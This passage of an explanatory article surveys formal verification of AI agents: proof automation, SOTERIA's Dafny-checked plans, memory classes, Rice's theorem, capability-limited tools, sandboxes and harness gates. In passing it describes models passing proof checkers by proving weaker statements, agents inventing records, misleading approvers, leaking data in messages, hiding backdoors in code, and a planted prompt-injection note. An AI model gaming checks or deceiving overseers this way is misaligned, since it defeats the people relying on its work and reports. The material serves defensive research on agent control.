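- A payment subtracts one from both. Since n was at least one, it remains at least zero.

It follows that p never exceeds a, however many approvals there are.

Kundu and colleagues automated proofs of this kind for trace refinement in CSP. Their program matches points in the specification with points in the implementation, works out what must be true of the data at each pair, and passes the resulting formulas to a theorem prover. In one example, the specification multiplies numbers by four on two separate links, while the implementation doubles them twice and sends them over one shared link. FDR ran out of memory after several hours with 32-bit numbers. Their program proved the refinement for integers of any size in less than two minutes. The program checks only traces, so it can't rule out deadlock.

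Parashkevov notes that when users can't prove a property, they can hardly tell whether they need more time or more skill, or whether the property is false. A model checker returns a counterexample when a property is false. It therefore makes sense to search a small version of the system for faults before trying to prove anything about the full one.

The main obstacle to proof has been labour. The machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, had taken a team roughly 20 person-years by 2009. Language models can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should remove much of this work for protocols and system software. Their mistakes do little harm, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. But a model can also pass the checker by proving a weaker statement or adding a convenient assumption, so a person still has to read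 the statement and the assumptions. Much of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In July 2026, Ishibashi and Ogata still built their simple protocols by hand and relied on knowledge of the protocols to propose how the states match.

Proofs are also easier to double-check than most searches, because a second program can recheck a finished proof, whereas a search that finds no violation usually outputs only the word "passed". Search programs do sometimes contain errors. Laveaux and colleagues found that a published algorithm for failures-divergences refinement was wrong, although its designers had stated a theorem that it was correct. In 2017, Cocotec listed a fix for a bug in FDR that could produce incorrect results when a user ran several checks in one session, though only for extremely small models.

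## Why open-ended agents escape finite models

Compression, symmetry and the other ways to handle large state spaces all start from a description of the system. An open-ended agent's tasks, plans or tools are not fixed before it runs, so that description may not exist or may leave out what matters, and a faster checker would not solve either problem.

### Plans made during the run

An airline's customer service agent that works in a plain loop has no workflow until a customer writes to it. Explicit graphs, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call the dominant pattern for teams of agents, fix only part of the workflow in advance, because a single node can be an agent that makes its own plans. If agents can also start other agents, nobody knows beforehand which processes a CSP model should contain.

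The agent can instead write its plan in a form that software can check before the agent acts. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model does this each time the customer writes, producing a graph of steps with a condition on each branch. The proof checker Dafny then tests whether every tool call gets valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path follows the airline's policy.

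Suppose the policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, works out how many hours have passed, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. The plan can't get stuck at this branch, because "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case. But it never checks whether the passenger has flown part of the trip, so Dafny rejects it. The language model then reads the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

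A plan is more likely to pass the check if the model can build it from smaller plans that have already passed, such as a standard cancellation. With smaller plans available, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. A gate also checks each call during the run, in case the plan never passed or the agent departs from it.

ZipperGen could play a similar role for a team of agents, because it derives deadlock-free programs from any well-typed workflow, including one a model has just written.

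The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, here involving terminals, files and documents.

| Tasks | Completed without SOTERIA | Completed without SOTERIA or a violation | Completed with SOTERIA, all without a violation | Cost per task without and with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
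| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

Conversations cost more because the agent needs a new plan after every message. With GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the cost of an airline task rose four- to sevenfold. The customer also has to wait, since only about half the plans passed at the first attempt and each retry takes another model call and another proof. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and making that plan saved more computation than it used.

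The proofs contributed little to these gains. He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, safe completion was 44% with unchecked plans, 46% with checked plans, 50% with the smaller plans added and 60% with the gate. With Gemini, the figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The plan may still have helped the agent recover after the gate blocked a call. The absence of violations is only modestly impressive, because the gate enforces the same formulas that define a violation, and the team corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

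A plan can also go out of date. *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that users clarify their wishes over several turns and that the outside world can change while the agent acts. A plan that was correct when Dafny verified it may be wrong by the time the agent reaches the cancellation, so a gate is still necessary.

### Agents with growing memories

An agent that keeps notes can behave differently after every note. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by what the harness lets them remember between steps. They define a trace as a sequence of perception-action pairs. The number of possible perceptions and actions must be finite, so the harness has to sort free text into a fixed set of categories.

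| What the agent can keep | Its possible traces | What a checker can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of information | Regular: a finite-state machine can describe them | Whether the agent can break a finite-state rule |
| A fixed amount, plus a stack of any height | Context-free: a finite-state machine with a stack can describe them | The same, but not always whether two such agents have the same traces |
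| A store that it can extend, reread and change freely | Recursively enumerable: a program can list them one by one | In general, not even whether the agent can reach a particular state |

One example is an agent that books flights. In the simplest design, the harness stores a destination, a date and a budget, each from a fixed list of values. The agent asks for whatever is missing and then books the flight.

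A stack lets the agent interrupt one task for another. If the user says "check my calendar before booking", the agent puts the booking aside, checks the calendar and returns to the booking. Interruptions can nest to any depth, but the agent can return only to the task it interrupted last. The refund policy with unlimited stored approvals, which no finite-state machine can express, also fits this class. The stack holds one mark for each unused approval, and each payment removes one.

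In the third design, the agent saves search results and notes in files and can reread them at any time. A finite program with such a store can carry out any computation. Like the rows of agents described earlier, this agent could make an unapproved payment exactly when some computation finishes. By Turing's result, no checker can always tell whether that will happen.

Several simple agents can together form a system of this kind. If each agent has a fixed amount of memory, so does the team, although their numbers of states multiply. But if they share a file that can grow without limit, the team can compute anything a single agent with such a file could.

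A harness can also provide memory by accident. An agent without a notes file can store notes in calendar entry descriptions and read them later. The first two rows of the table therefore apply only if no tool gives the agent hidden storage. Koohestani and colleagues likewise assume that the language model's context carries no information that the design is supposed to exclude.

Disks are finite, so every real agent technically has finitely many states. Step limits and storage quotas make the limit explicit, but a one-megabyte quota still allows 2 to the power of 8 million possible contents. Developers gain more by keeping the facts that determine permission out of the store. If the gate records approvals in its own few states and never reads the agent's notes, the developer can prove the refund rule without knowing what the notes contain.

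### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem covers "never pays without approval" but not "contains fewer than 1,000 lines", which concerns only the code.

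The theorem therefore rules out a checker that can be applied to any agent, always finishes and is always right. Useful checkers give up one of these properties. Some can be applied only to agents with a fixed workflow or bounded memory, while others sometimes raise false alarms, answer "don't know" or run for ever.

Rice's theorem also does not prevent a proof about one particular agent. It implies only that no single method can find such a proof, or a counterexample, for every program. The earlier proof that payments never outnumber approvals holds even if the language model could in principle carry out any computation, because the proof depends only on a few lines of harness code written to be easy to check.

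### One event that can do anything

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a command line so that it can repair its own scripts. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the order database are now the same event, "run command". A rule can allow or forbid that event, but it can't distinguish between the two deletions.

Checking the text of each command doesn't solve this reliably, because the agent can write a script in one call and run it in the next. The second call shows only the script's name. By Rice's theorem, no filter can decide for every script whether it would delete the database, so a filter that never misses a dangerous script must reject some harmless ones.

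Narrower tools restore the distinction. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The harness determines which capability each tool call needs and blocks the call if the skill hasn't declared it. A separate program analyses the skill's scripts in advance and calculates the largest set of effects they could have. When it can't determine what a command does, it assumes the command could do anything.

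The language model can still choose any call in this scheme. With ten capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls, which Metere considers few enough to search completely. Many tasks need far more than eight calls, but a harness can refuse undeclared capabilities one call at a time in a run of any length. However, the formal definition of the guarantee is too strict because it also counts refused calls, and a harness cannot stop an unconstrained model from requesting a capability it will be refused.

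*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* doesn't measure how much less useful agents become with narrower tools. Such tools certainly prevent some improvisation. An agent with a command line can write a small program to convert an unfamiliar file format, but an agent with only "read order" and "send email" can't. The closest evidence is the Toolathlon result above, although SOTERIA blocked individual calls and left the tools unchanged. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks without SOTERIA and 8 with it. But 8 of the 13 involved a violation, so it completed more tasks safely with SOTERIA.

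A compromise is to keep the command line but confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment with copies of the files and no network access. The formal model can then treat everything the agent does inside the sandbox as one event and add a separate event for each action that affects anything outside, such as copying a finished file to the real system. The shop can require approval for those actions. This works as long as damage to the copies doesn't matter and the agent can't break out.

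### Permitted actions with false or harmful contents

Even with narrow tools, the agent can follow every rule about the order of events and still do harm. It may look up a customer it made up, as the agents in *The Verifier Tax* often did. It may mislead the employee who approves the refund, or send the customer an insulting reply. The trace records only that there was a lookup, a request for approval and a message.

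Metere calculates that an attacker who manipulates the model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. For ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits. But the calculation covers only which capability the model uses. If the model is allowed to send email, it can leak a whole customer file in the text of one message.

Some of these failures have exact remedies. The harness can record where each identifier and amount came from. One of SOTERIA's rules requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which rules out invented amounts. For misleading summaries, the harness can show the employee the customer's own message and the order record next to the agent's account, but the employee still has to read them.

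Free text is harder to check. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) has language models label each sentence, for example as "states a feature", so that a checker can apply rules to the sequence of labels. The result is exact only if the labels are right. In a test on product-launch emails, two models disagreed on one of 189 labels, but they agreed on two that contradicted the reference labels, and one of those two changed a verdict.

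Formalising the rules raises the same difficulty. No procedure can decide whether a formula matches what a policy's author meant, but a single example can show that it doesn't. Shashank therefore has two language models formalise each requirement independently, then uses a solver to find cases where their versions differ. In a study of four hardware designs, at least one model was wrong in each of the 45 disagreements. When the models agreed, both were right nine times and both were wrong twice.

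Agreement between models also led to an error in a test on gift cards. A load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus, and the program had to reject any load that would take the balance over $500. The request didn't specify whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both formalising models assumed that it did, as did the three models that wrote the code, so the system certified three programs that broke the intended rule. The fix was to have another model interpret each ambiguous phrase differently. If this changed a requirement, the system asked the person who made the request which reading they meant.

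### What researchers have verified so far

In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies combined soundness, completeness, scalability, correct meaning and usefulness. The review uses "completeness" loosely, often to mean covering a whole plan. In the stricter sense, a complete checker never rejects a safe agent. Rice's theorem shows that no checker can be both sound and complete in this sense for all agents.

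The review also graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. Seven got the lowest grade, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two got "moderate". These grades may be too high, because GRADE's guidelines start observational evidence at "low", whereas Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high" and then deducted levels.

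The review's list of studies is also incomplete. One person selected the studies from a search in May 2026. When the team repeated the search in September, it found only 13 of the original 38 studies and 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. Ten of those 11 were already available in May, including *PAT-Agent* and *AgentGuard*. The conclusion that no study had achieved all five aims therefore covers only part of the field, and it predates SOTERIA.

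The range of 5 to 30 actions is what researchers had tried, not a limit on every method. The review says that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of a plan, and it counts every token in the model's vocabulary, about 100,000, as a choice at each step. A checker that works with tool calls has far fewer choices, and it can merge sequences that lead to the same state. A gate needs only the current state, so its work per action needn't grow as the run gets longer.

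Still, the largest agent runs are far bigger than anything in these studies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest ...* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. If each agent acted once a minute, the run contained more than 50 million actions.

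A computer could check the finished proof, so nobody needed a model of those agents to trust their answer. Most tasks have no such test of the result. Even a correct proof doesn't show what else the agents did during the run, such as whether they used computers without permission.

### Whether guarantees on the harness are enough

For many deployments, a checked harness covers the actions that the operator fears most. Shashank tested this on an assistant that handles returns for an online store, with seven tools and eleven rules, nine of which a program could check. The test divides the rules into three classes:

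| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Enforced | The rule holds whatever the model proposes |
| Delegated | The rule holds only while the model behaves |
| Broken | The rule can fail even if the model behaves |

A harness of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine rules but broke the other because two of the store's instructions conflicted. When a customer asked for a person, the assistant had to hand over at once, but it also had to ask whether the customer needed anything else before ending the conversation. A plain loop with no gate enforced none of the rules itself, and the solver immediately found a way to make it pay an improper refund of $406.

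In 18 test runs with three Claude models, the gate never had to block a call. The models also ignored a planted note telling them to skip the confirmation. Ordinary testing would therefore have shown little difference between the two harnesses. But the enforced rules would still hold if a better attack fooled the model.

The opposing view is that such guarantees cover the easy part. The review by Dantas and colleagues found that, of seven verification and enforcement systems, six didn't check whether identifiers and credentials were genuine, and the seventh did so only partly. Only one dealt with interactions between agents, and that was also only partly. Suppose a shop limits each agent to refunds of €100. Two agents could each refund €90 on the same order without breaking their own limits. A shared gate could prevent this, but only if someone had thought of it. Deception is worse, because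 a person's approval is no safeguard if the agent can mislead that person.

Which view is right depends on whether the worst outcome requires an action that the harness can recognise. An unapproved refund does, and so does deleting a database if deletion has its own tool. The shop can reasonably rely on a gate for both, even if it knows little about the model. An agent that advises patients can do its worst damage by sending a message, the one action it must always be allowed to take. An agent that writes software for days with a command line falls in between. A sandbox can contain its commands, but the finished code must eventually leave the sandbox, and a checker that receives only the event "deliver code" can't detect a back door in it.
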